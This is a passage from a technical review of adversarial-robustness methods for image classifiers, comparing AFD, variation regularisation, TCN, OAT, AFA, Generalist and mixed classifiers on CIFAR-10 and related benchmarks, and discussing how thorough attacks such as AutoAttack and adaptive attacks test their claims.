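The two papers on training networks with logit pairing report results at one attack budget per dataset. Engstrom and colleagues' curves run from 0 to 16/255, the budget of the original claim. In *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020) aimed to resist attacks larger than those used in training, and tested CIFAR-10 networks at up to 32/255.

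Their method, AFD, treats clean and attacked images as two domains, as AdvProp does, but tries to remove the difference instead of giving each domain its own parameters. It starts from a bound in the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a classifier trained on one population of images performs on another:

error on attacked images ≤ error on clean images + d/2 + c.

Here d measures how well a two-way classifier can separate the features of the two populations, and the method treats c as a constant.

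The network has a feature extractor F, which is a ResNet-18 without its last layer, and a classifier, which is that last layer. A discriminator D receives the features together with the correct label. For each batch, the trainer attacks the images with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and makes three updates:

1. The feature extractor and classifier learn to label the clean images.
2. The discriminator learns to give clean features a high score and attacked features a low one.
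3. The feature extractor learns to raise the discriminator's score for attacked features.

With s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), the losses for the second and third updates are

L_D = s(−D(F(x), y)) + s(D(F(x′), y)),

L_F = s(−D(F(x′), y)).

If the discriminator scores an attacked image −2, L_F is 2.13. If the features change so that the score rises to 2, L_F falls to 0.13. The classifier never trains on attacked images, so any robustness has to come from the features.

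The discriminator needs the label because two populations can match even when individual images don't. If an attack gave every cat dog features and every dog cat features, the overall mixture could stay the same. A discriminator given the correct label can detect that the attacked cats have the wrong features.

A second version of AFD uses the losses of the Wasserstein GAN, an image-generating method designed to keep gradients useful even when the discriminator separates the two groups well. The table compares both versions with other training methods on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the area under the accuracy-versus-budget curve, scaled so that 1 means perfect accuracy at every budget up to 32/255.

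| Training | Clean | PGD-20, about 8/255 | AutoAttack, about 8/255 | Area, PGD-20 | Area, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.92 | 40.07 | 36.14 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| TRADES | 81.94 | 53.30 | 43.48 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| AFD, first version | 86.82 | 44.35 | 34.46 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| AFD, Wasserstein version | 85.95 | 59.38 | 37.33 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Under PGD, the Wasserstein version has twice the area of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its lead over adversarial training shrinks to 0.02, and TRADES is slightly ahead of it. If straight lines join the accuracies at the tested budgets, accuracy on clean images and at 8/255 alone accounts for about 0.20 of its 0.24 area, so it can have little robustness at 16 and 32/255. On CIFAR-100, its area is 0.18 under PGD, compared with 0.13 for adversarial training, but both have an area of 0.13 under AutoAttack.

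The PGD test was also weak at large budgets. Its 20 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 40/255, so the attack has little room to change direction at a budget of 32/255. The 22-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255 also suggests gradient masking.

Bashivan and colleagues offer further evidence that a discriminator is better than a plain distance. On MNIST, a network trained with a penalty on ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ reached only about 80% accuracy under attack and did poorly at larger budgets. They also found that 12 independent directions capture 99% of the variation in AFD's CIFAR-10 features, compared with 75 after adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so AFD's features carry little information beyond the class, as expected if training removes whatever an attack can change. Neither measurement shows how the features respond to attacks that PGD misses.

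### A bound on the loss under a larger attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, state the smoothness assumption explicitly. They define the variation of the features at a budget ε as

V(ε) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ within ε of x of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

This is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images. Let R₁ be the expected worst-case loss at the training budget ε₁, and R₂ the same loss at a larger budget ε₂. Then

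R₂ − R₁ ≤ ρ · σ · V(ε₂),

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and σ how fast the logits can change with the features.

The proof starts with the worst image at ε₁ and the worst at ε₂. Both lie within ε₂ of the original, so their features are at most V(ε₂) apart on average. Their logits can then differ by at most σ times that distance, and their losses by at most ρ times the difference in logits.

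A trainer who doesn't know ε₂ can't measure V(ε₂), so Dai and colleagues assume an "expansion function" s that links it to the training budget:

V(ε₂) ≤ s(V(ε₁)).

The function must increase steadily, start from s(0) = 0, and hold for every feature extractor the network could learn. This is easy to satisfy for linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values, because doubling every change to the image doubles the movement of the features. The feature that stays at zero until 8/255 violates the condition, since its variation is zero at 8/255 but positive at 9/255. Dai and colleagues prove that the function exists for linear features but leave the question open for neural networks.

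They looked for this relationship by measuring variation in 315 saved versions of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. Variation at 16/255 always stayed below a fixed, fairly small multiple of variation at 8/255. This is encouraging, but true variation could be higher because they used a gradient search to find the pairs of images, and it may have missed pairs that vary more. The networks were also trained in similar ways, so the pattern may not hold for others.

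The following figures show what the bound predicts for two CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255.

| Penalty on variation | Variation at 8/255 | Loss at 8/255 | Predicted upper limit at 16/255 | Measured loss at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4.90 | 0.93 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| Yes | 0.98 | 1.26 | 3.64 | 1.76 |

The penalty reduces the rise in loss from 1.51 to 0.50, as the theory suggests. But the bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee here. Even the smaller of the two limits is well above 2.30, the loss on every image for a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%.

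A smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy either. Dividing all the logits by five would divide their variation by five without changing any answers. The regularised network's higher loss at 8/255 is consistent with somewhat less confident predictions, so its accuracy under AutoAttack is stronger evidence for the method.

### What variation regularisation gains

Variation regularisation adds λ times the variation at the training budget to the loss of PGD training. To estimate the variation, the trainer starts two copies of each image at random points within the budget, then moves both for ten steps to push their logits apart. This search doesn't use the label, whereas logit pairing compares the clean image with the attack that most raises the loss, so it can miss a change that moves the logits a long way without raising the loss. The extra search means training takes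 more compute.

Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 and 12/255, and averaged the accuracies over three runs.

| λ | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.01 | 47.44 | 27.79 |
| 0.05 | 82.70 | 48.38 | 29.55 |
| 0.1 | 81.79 | 48.65 | 29.89 |
| 0.3 | 78.87 | 49.16 | 31.89 |
| 0.5 | 74.24 | 48.62 | 33.07 |

The strongest penalty raises accuracy by 5.28 points at 12/255 but lowers it by 8.77 points on clean images. Its accuracy curve is flatter than that of ordinary adversarial training, starting lower and crossing it before 8/255. The weakest penalty has a better trade-off. It adds 1.76 points at 12/255 and loses 0.31 on clean images, a loss within the spread between runs. A wide network gained 6.38 points at 12/255 and lost 13.20 on clean images.

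These gains are modest, but they hold under AutoAttack at a budget the network never trained on. They also extend to other kinds of attack. With λ = 0.5, accuracy rose from 4.17% to 19.91% on a test that combined 8/255 attacks with small shifts in pixel positions. All the results may be slightly too high because each saved model was chosen by its robust accuracy on the test set.

Dai and colleagues compare their method with training at 8/255 because they assume the trainer doesn't know the larger attack budget. A trainer who expects larger attacks could train at 12/255, as Teymourian and colleagues did with SORA. The SORA figures for that budget come from PGD-10 rather than AutoAttack, so they don't show which approach is better.

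### Aligning individual activations

In *FGAA*, Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to align features more selectively. They measure alignment by comparing which channels are active in a clean image and in its attacked version. They average each channel over the image and call it active if its average is at least e⁻², or about 14%, of the largest channel's average. The overlap ratio is the number of channels active in both images divided by the number active in either. If channels 1 to 4 are active in the clean image and channels 3 to 6 in the attacked one, the ratio is 2/6.

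In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled this ratio under PGD-20 for the two classes shown. The ratio doesn't measure how much an active channel changes, so the model can give two images different answers even when their overlap is 1. It also compares the clean image with one attacked version at a time, so it covers only one attack strength.

Their method, fine-grained activation alignment, adds a small module near the end of the network. The module learns how important each feature is for each class and adjusts the individual feature values accordingly. Kuang and colleagues report that this improves robustness by up to 39.84% over standard adversarial training. A gain that large needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack, especially because the module uses a predicted class when the true one is unknown. An attacker who changes that prediction may also change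 which features the module emphasises.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) attributes the conflict between accuracy and robustness to a mismatch between input images and the network's internal features, especially for images near the boundary between two classes. To find these images, the method attacks each training image with a reduced budget, η·ε, where η is between 0 and 1. If the attack changes the network's prediction, the method uses the reduced budget to train on that image. Otherwise, it uses the full ε. The method also makes two randomly altered versions of each image, attacks both and averages the attacked images. It trains the network so that its prediction for this average matches the average of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. Training uses two attack strengths, but the smaller one is meant to protect accuracy on clean images, and the objective doesn't address attacks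 larger than ε.

Even when some features are trained to be insensitive to attacks, others in the network can still reveal them. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) separates features that stay the same under attack from those that show whether an attack has taken place. A discriminator using the second group distinguishes clean from attacked images almost perfectly, so the paper proposes sending each kind to its own classifier to avoid losing accuracy on clean images. The system must then choose a classifier for each image, which a single set of features was meant to make unnecessary. An attacker who knows the discriminator can also look for harmful changes to an image that the discriminator still classifies as clean.

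## How much clean accuracy do these methods keep?

Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by eleven points. Networks that adjust to the attack are meant to recover most of that loss. How much they can recover depends on why the accuracy fell. The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness may be inherent in the images, or current training may fail to find a network that has both.

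### Features that an attacker can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task that forces a choice between robustness and accuracy. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature equals η times the class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

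Suppose p is 0.9, η is 0.1 and there are 900 weak features. A classifier that reads only the strong feature is right 90% of the time. A single weak feature is little better than a coin toss, but averaging all 900 divides the noise by √900 = 30. The average then has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.033, so a classifier that reads its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

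An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class. Their average becomes 0.1 in the wrong direction, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8. Its sign doesn't change, so the classifier that relies on it stays at 90% accuracy.

No combination of the features avoids this. The strong feature is misleading for 10% of inputs, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least nine tenths of those right. It can do this only by following the weak features instead of the strong one. The attack creates the same conflict in the other 90% of inputs, but there the strong feature is correct, so the classifier gets at least nine tenths of them wrong. In general, if the strong feature is correct for a share p of inputs, a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p), which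 is 9% here.

The result applies to one fixed classifier facing a large enough attack. At a budget of 0.05, the classifier that uses the weak features is still right 93.3% of the time, more often than the one that uses the strong feature. It becomes the less accurate of the two at a budget of about 0.06. A network given the budget could use the weak features below that point and the strong feature above it, so conditioning on the budget could help even in this task.

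### Room for both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) object in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are further apart than those in the artificial task. There, the noise can take any value, so the same input can come from either class. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, nearly seven times the usual attack budget.

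Classes are r-separated if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Such classes provably allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. This classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. For a clean image, the distance is zero for the correct class and at least 2r for every other. An attack smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the correct class stays less than r away and every other class stays more than r away.

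Building this classifier would require every possible image of each class, but training uses only a sample. A new picture of a cat could be closer to a dog in the training set (0.25) than to any cat in it (0.3) without contradicting the measured separation. The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it from 50,000 images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, but as a proof of concept they built networks that are accurate and robust on some of them.

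They attributed the lost accuracy to training. The most robust methods they tested, including PGD training and TRADES, were much more accurate on training images than on test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random features during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. With TRADES, this narrowed the gap and raised both clean and robust test accuracy. The networks trained without dropout had therefore not reached whatever limit the data impose.

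### AFA under ordinary PGD

Zhao and colleagues report large gains in clean accuracy from AFA. Besides PGD training and TRADES, they combined it with interpolated adversarial training (IAT), which trains on blends of pairs of images, and MART, which gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, measured under PGD attack in every column except the clean one.

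| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks | 95.2 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| PGD | 86.9 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 68.8 | 46.2 | 72.4 |
| PGD with AFA | 95.8 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 77.9 |
| TRADES | 83.2 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 53.8 | 73.3 |
| TRADES with AFA | 95.4 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 52.6 | 77.9 |
| IAT | 92.9 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 73.5 | 46.2 | 77.0 |
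| IAT with AFA | 96.1 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 73.7 | 46.2 | 76.7 |
| MART | 83.6 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 72.3 | 55.3 | 74.1 |
| MART with AFA | 95.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 56.1 | 78.8 |

With PGD training, AFA improves every column. Clean accuracy rises by 8.9 points, to slightly above that of ordinary training, and accuracy at 8/255 rises by 3.8 points.

The other methods benefit less evenly from AFA. Adding it to TRADES raises clean accuracy by 12.2 points but lowers accuracy at 8/255 from 53.8% to 52.6%. Adding it to IAT raises clean accuracy by 3.2 points from 92.9%, but accuracy drops by 2.1 points at 1/255 and 2.7 at 2/255, so the average falls slightly. Without AFA, IAT's average is within a point of the average for PGD with AFA. Since IAT trains on clean images as well as attacked ones, part of AFA's advantage over plain PGD training may come from adding clean images.

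Much of the extra clean accuracy disappears under the smallest attack. PGD training with AFA is 8.9 points more accurate than plain PGD training on clean images, but only 5.5 points more accurate at 1/255. MART with AFA loses 11.6 points between clean images and 1/255, then only 0.1 between 1/255 and 2/255. This uneven drop may mean that the attack at 2/255 missed some changes that would have fooled the model.

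This pattern is stronger on Tiny-ImageNet. AFA raises the clean accuracy of PGD training from 50.4% to 64.5%, but accuracy at 1/255 rises only from 44.6% to 46.8%, and at 2/255 it falls from 38.8% to 35.3%. At 4/255 and 8/255, the two networks are within 0.3 points of each other. The average of these five accuracies rises by 2.6 points, entirely because of the gain on clean images. On SVHN, the gains extend to stronger attacks. With seven-step PGD training, AFA raises accuracy from 93.4% to 97.5% on clean images, from 87.3% to 96.1% at 1/255 and from 72.1% to 79.3% at 4/255, but only from 51.3% to 52.6% at 8/255.

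Each AFA row describes a single classifier that a user could deploy without knowing the attack strength.

### TCN with the right setting and with a fixed one

Hou and Liu tested one TCN, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, against PGD-20 attacks, both with the setting matched to each attack and with the setting fixed.

| Setting | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
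| Matched to each attack | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |
| Fixed at 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 | 62.31 |
| Fixed at 1/255 | 92.86 | 87.46 | 79.48 | 58.06 | 22.16 | 68.00 |
| Fixed at 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |

The first row combines results from five classifiers. Its clean accuracy of 93.85% comes from the setting at 0, which has almost no resistance to attacks of 8/255. Its 45.16% accuracy at 8/255 comes from a setting that classifies only 87.44% of clean images correctly. No single setting achieves both, so the 74.66% average applies only if the user knows the strength of every attack in advance.

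If half the images are clean and half carry attacks of 8/255, the matched results suggest an overall accuracy of 69.5%. A user who can't tell clean images from attacked ones gets 66.3% on the same mix with the network fixed at 8/255 and 52.8% with it fixed at 0. Fixing it at 0 gives higher overall accuracy than fixing it at 8/255 only if the attacker changes fewer than about 16% of the images. Even then, 0 may be the wrong choice, because an attacker can target the images where a mistake does most harm.

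Setting the network to the attack's true strength doesn't always give the best score either. Against attacks of 4/255, the network scores 69.80% when fixed at 8/255 and 66.36% when set to 4/255.

If a user doesn't know the attack strength, the row with TCN fixed at 8/255 gives the relevant comparison with ordinary networks. At this setting, TCN beats ordinary training at 8/255 by 3.37 points on clean images and 2.06 points against attacks at 8/255. It also wins at strengths missing from training, by 3.99 points at 5/255 and 2.65 points at 7/255. Compared with ordinary training at random budgets, it has about the same clean accuracy and is almost six points better at 8/255. TCN therefore has an advantage even without adjustment, though a smaller one than with it.

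Hou and Liu also trained TCN on harder datasets. The next table averages their results over the same five test budgets. TCN again uses the setting matched to each budget, and "five networks" means using the ordinary network trained at that budget. The last column gives the best average of any single ordinary network.

| Dataset | Network | TCN | Five networks | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
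| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 74.66 | 73.96 | 70.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 76.17 | 75.92 | 73.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 46.57 | 47.31 | 42.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.05 | 50.76 | 47.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 45.74 | 48.18 | 46.16 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 49.42 | 54.25 | 51.92 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, TCN nearly matches or beats five separate networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, it does worse on average than one ordinary network trained at 4/255, even though TCN is given the attack strength and the ordinary network isn't. The wide TCN is 68.48% accurate on clean images but only 21.82% accurate at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the network trained at that strength. These results don't support Hou and Liu's claim that TCN matches or surpasses a full set of specialised networks.

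The CIFAR-100 result for ResNet-18 is also uncertain. Hou and Liu report 70.71% accuracy on clean images and 20.34% under attacks of size 8/255. But when they varied the share of clean images in training, none of the four settings exceeded 68.68% on clean images or 18.18% under those attacks.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy less on some tasks. Hou and Liu also trained text classifiers on AG News, a collection of news articles, against an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Clean accuracy was 94.2% without adversarial training and 93.1% after training at the largest attack size. TCN scored 94.1%, but adversarial training had lowered accuracy by only about a point.

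### The exchange rate in OAT

On SVHN, moving OAT from its most robust setting to its most accurate one raises clean accuracy by 2.64 points but lowers accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by 24.84 points, a loss of more than nine points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained. On CIFAR-10, TCN loses about five points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained when moved from its 8/255 setting to its 0 setting.

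Wang and colleagues, who developed OAT, compared it with ordinary networks trained separately at each value of λ. Together, these networks trace a curve showing how much robustness is available at each level of clean accuracy. OAT stayed close to this curve on the SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 datasets, and sometimes did better. It also stayed close on SVHN under FGSM, PGD-20 and a version of FGSM with momentum. OAT therefore spares the user from training many networks, but offers mostly the same trade-offs.

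This also holds for smaller networks. OATS is the version with adjustable width. With 75% of the channels, its most robust setting was 0.67 points more accurate on clean images and 1.34 points more accurate under attack than the most robust comparable network.

Zhao and colleagues included OAT in their CIFAR-10 test. With λ = 0.2, it scored 90.4% on clean images and 34.6% against attacks of size 8/255. With λ = 0.5, it scored 88.7% and 40.4%. Its averages over the five budgets were 71.3% and 72.1%, compared with 77.9% for AFA with PGD training. But OAT's default training doesn't include λ = 0.5, and a user who knew the images were clean could get higher clean accuracy by choosing λ = 0.

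### Averaging two networks during training

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, keep more clean accuracy without giving the finished network any setting. Their method, Generalist, trains two copies of a network, one on clean images and the other on attacked images. A third copy holds a running average of their weights:

θ ← 0.999 · θ + 0.001 · (γ · θ₁ + (1 − γ) · θ₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks being trained, and γ sets how much each contributes to the average. After the first 75 passes through the training data, the method copies the averaged weights back into both networks at regular intervals. Each network then continues training on its own kind of image. Only the averaged network is kept at the end, so the final model is no larger than an ordinary one.

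Averaging weights can easily fail, as Rebuffi and colleagues found when they mixed two separately trained networks. Generalist keeps its two networks close by restarting them from the same weights. Its theory gives some support to this step. Let s be the most that the loss on a test image can change when the trainer replaces one training example. For the averaged network,

s ≤ Σ γₐ · sₐ + C · Σ γₐ · ‖θₐ − θ̄‖²,

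where sₐ is the same quantity for network a, γₐ is its share of the average, θ̄ is the previous averaged weights and C is a constant. The second sum grows as the networks move away from the previous average. The bound concerns sensitivity to the training data, so it doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

The table compares Generalist with standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. The attack budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

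| Dataset | Network | Standard, clean | Standard, AutoAttack | Generalist, clean | Generalist, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.32 | 44.37 | 89.09 | 46.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32 | 46.11 | 91.03 | 52.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 60.10 | 23.87 | 62.97 | 23.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-32-10 | 57.74 | 25.64 | 66.66 | 26.86 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 | 65.48 | 35.88 |
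| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46 | 38.14 | 68.92 | 39.60 |

Generalist improves both accuracies in every row. Training one ResNet-18 on equal parts of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images raised clean accuracy to 87.34% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.06%. Separating the two tasks during training therefore seems to help, even though the final network has one set of weights. On ImageNet the gains are small, and the ResNet-50 reaches 65.48% clean accuracy, still about ten points below one trained the ordinary way.

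With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Generalist scores 50.01% under PGD-20 at 8/255, and it beats TCN fixed at 8/255 on both clean and attacked images. This is partly due to a better training recipe, because Wang and colleagues' standard network already scored 48.29%, compared with 43.10% for Hou and Liu's. The two methods improve on their own baselines by similar amounts. However, Generalist trains at only one non-zero strength, and these tests don't measure its accuracy between 0 and 8/255.

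### Mixing the answers of two classifiers

Another approach keeps an accurate classifier and a robust one and mixes their answers. Let p be the ordinary network's class probabilities, q those of the robust network and α the robust network's share. The mixture is

(1 − α) · p + α · q.

AFA blends features inside one network, while this method blends the final probabilities of two, so it usually has to store and run both.

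Suppose an attacker makes the ordinary network give a wrong class a probability of 1, but the robust network still gives the correct class a probability m higher than that wrong class. The mixture stays correct if α · m > 1 − α, or α > 1/(1 + m). If m is 0.2, α must exceed about 0.83.

On a clean image, the ordinary network can correct the robust one's mistakes. If α is 0.85 and the ordinary network is certain of the right class, the mixture is correct whenever the robust network favours a wrong class by a probability margin of less than 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Mixing therefore works best when the robust network is confident in its correct answers and unsure of its wrong ones. MixedNUTS increases this difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's scores before mixing.

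Adaptive smoothing uses an additional network to choose α for each image. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists the method's mixed classifier at 95.23% on clean images and 68.06% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is about that of an ordinary network, and it is far more robust than the other networks compared so far. But as with AFA, the attacker's changes to an image can also affect how the system mixes its parts, so a convincing test has to attack the additional network too.

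### Larger networks and more images

Extra training images can raise both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by more than most changes to the training method. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, the leading CIFAR-10 entry, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images, scored 91.10% on clean images and 65.87% under attack at 8/255. The best entry with the same type of network and no extra images scored 85.29% and 57.14%. A smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra images beat that entry on both measures, with 89.48% and 62.76%. These results agree with Yang and colleagues' view that much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from training.

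The extra images can be artificially generated. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of the leaderboard, including a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, trained with 100 million generated images. It scores 87.35% on clean images and 58.50% under attack. TCN fixed at 8/255 has almost the same clean accuracy but scores only 45.16% under PGD-20, even though PGD-20 is a weaker test.

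Later networks have reached higher robust accuracy. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists three RobustBench results for WideResNet-70-16 networks, with accuracies of 66.1%, 70.7% and 71.1% under AutoAttack. It doesn't give their clean accuracies, and because it lists only three results, the highest may not be the current record.

The next table compares the main CIFAR-10 results. The attack budget is 8/255 for every method except adaptive smoothing, for which HyperAI doesn't state a budget.

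| Method | Network | Extra images | Clean | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA with PGD training | Wide ResNet | None | 95.8 | 50.0 | PGD |
| TCN, matched settings | ResNet-18 | None | 93.85 | 45.16 | PGD-20 |
| TCN, fixed at 8/255 | ResNet-18 | None | 87.44 | 45.16 | PGD-20 |
| Generalist | ResNet-18 | None | 89.09 | 46.07 | AutoAttack |
| Generalist | WideResNet-32-10 | None | 91.03 | 52.91 | AutoAttack |
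| Training with generated images | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.35 | 58.50 | AutoAttack and a further attack |
| RobustBench leader, late 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10 | 65.87 | AutoAttack |
| Adaptive smoothing | Two classifiers | Not stated | 95.23 | 68.06 | AutoAttack |

Only rows with similar networks, data and attacks allow a direct comparison. AFA's network is much larger than ResNet-18, and Zhao and colleagues say it has 28 layers in one place and 16 in another. The two highest robust accuracies come from a very large network with extra data and from a combination of two classifiers.

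AFA has the highest clean accuracy in the table, but its 50.0% accuracy under attack was measured with PGD. On the late-2020 leaderboard, seven adversarial defences had a clean accuracy above 90%. Under AutoAttack, the best of them scored 65.87% and the other six scored 36.45% or less.

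## Do the gains survive more thorough and larger attacks?

The best results for AFA and TCN come from PGD attacks of at most 8/255. PGD can miss harmful changes within a budget, so these results may overstate how robust the networks are. They also can't show what happens when an attacker uses a larger budget than the trainer planned for.

### What a convincing test needs

AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, is the minimum test of whether the gains hold up. Replacing a single gradient attack with the full set usually lowers an established defence's robust accuracy by a few percentage points. The six models at the top of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 table lost between 2.2 and 4.1 points when the full set replaced its first attack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. A much larger drop suggests that the gradient attack wasn't working properly on that model.

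AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so a defence with unusual parts also needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the defences had already been through adaptive tests by their inventors, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of every one with existing techniques. They read each paper and its code, worked out which part of the defence mattered, and aimed a simple gradient attack at it.

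An adaptive attack should be at least as effective as the plain attack it extends, because an attacker who knows more about the defence can still run the plain attack and keep whichever result is worse for the model. If a network's accuracy is 50% under PGD and 55% under an adaptive attack, the adaptive attack has failed, and 50% is the better estimate of the network's robustness. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, recommend making this comparison for defences that adjust themselves to each image.

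A test of a network with several branches must also let the attacker influence which branch the network uses. In Zhang and colleagues' dual-BN network, only the branch for attacked images was robust. A tester who sends every attacked image to that branch will measure its full robustness, even if the network could not select that branch by itself.

### Attacking the whole network

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) proposes a defence called dent, which adapts at test time. It argues that such a defence has the advantage of the last move, because it responds after the attacker has finished changing the image. But an attacker with a copy of the network can compute the response in advance, so moving last helps only if the response depends on something the attacker lacks, such as random numbers or the other images in a batch.

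Let W(x) be the blend that a network chooses for image x, and f(x, W(x)) its answer. Since the pixels determine the blend, the whole system is still one fixed function of the image. The attacker looks for a permitted change δ that raises

L( f(x + δ, W(x + δ)), y ).

The gradient of this loss has two parts:

dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (∂L/∂W) · (∂W/∂x).

Here ∂L/∂x is a pixel's effect on the loss when the blend is held fixed, and the product is its effect through the blend. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss directly by 0.2 but shifts the blend in a way that lowers the loss by 0.5. Brightening then lowers the loss by 0.3 overall, so the attacker should darken the pixel. An attacker who treats the blend as fixed will brighten it instead and lower the loss.

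A system that chooses between two complete branches is just as vulnerable. Suppose three permitted changes to an image would fool the clean branch, and the system recognises two of them as attacks. It sends those two to the robust branch, which may classify them correctly, but the third goes to the clean branch and fools it. The robust branch's accuracy therefore matters only if the attacker can't find a change that fools the clean branch without being recognised as an attack.

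### AFA under more steps

Zhao and colleagues tested AFA on CIFAR-10 with several attacks at 8/255, using 200 steps for both PGD and Auto-PGD. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | PGD | Auto-PGD | C&W | FGSM | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 41.3 | 44.75 | 45.3 | 56.1 | – |
| PGD with AFA | 43.3 | 46.72 | 48.3 | 81.1 | 48.2 |
| TRADES | 46.9 | 46.15 | 52.5 | 64.6 | – |
| TRADES with AFA | 47.1 | 48.31 | 51.0 | 80.3 | 52.2 |
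| IAT | 41.7 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 65.7 | – |
| IAT with AFA | 42.9 | 45.9 | 43.5 | 80.6 | 46.1 |
| MART | 49.1 | 47.1 | 53.4 | 64.3 | – |
| MART with AFA | 51.0 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 81.3 | 55.6 |

With PGD training, AFA's gain at 8/255 falls from 3.8 points in the ordinary PGD test to 2.0 points when the attack takes 200 steps. The other three training methods don't follow this pattern. With TRADES, for example, AFA goes from 1.2 points behind in the ordinary test to 0.2 points ahead in the 200-step test. On each network's lowest score across these attacks, AFA leads by 1 to 2 points in all four pairs.

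These results favour AFA. Training with it keeps between 3 and 12 points more clean accuracy than the same training without it, with no measured loss of robustness under the longer attack. But the table gives only averages for each attack separately. If PGD and Auto-PGD fool the model on different images, its accuracy under both together is lower than under either alone. Zhao and colleagues' tables include no result for the full AutoAttack.

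The accuracies under Auto-PGD also look too high. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during the attack and should usually do at least as well as plain PGD with the same number of steps. Here, the network trained by PGD with AFA was 3.4 points more accurate under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD. The network trained by PGD without AFA was also more accurate under Auto-PGD, so the cause is probably the attack's set-up, not AFA.

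### The adaptive attack on AFA

For their adaptive attack, Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker access to W0, the weight that AFA gives to the clean branch. The attacker tried to raise

α · (classification loss) + β · (loss on W0).

The loss on W0 is a binary cross-entropy, which grows as the weight moves away from a target between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues don't state in the journal version which target the attack used. They tried seven ratios of α to β, from 10:1 to 1:10, and reported the lowest accuracy.

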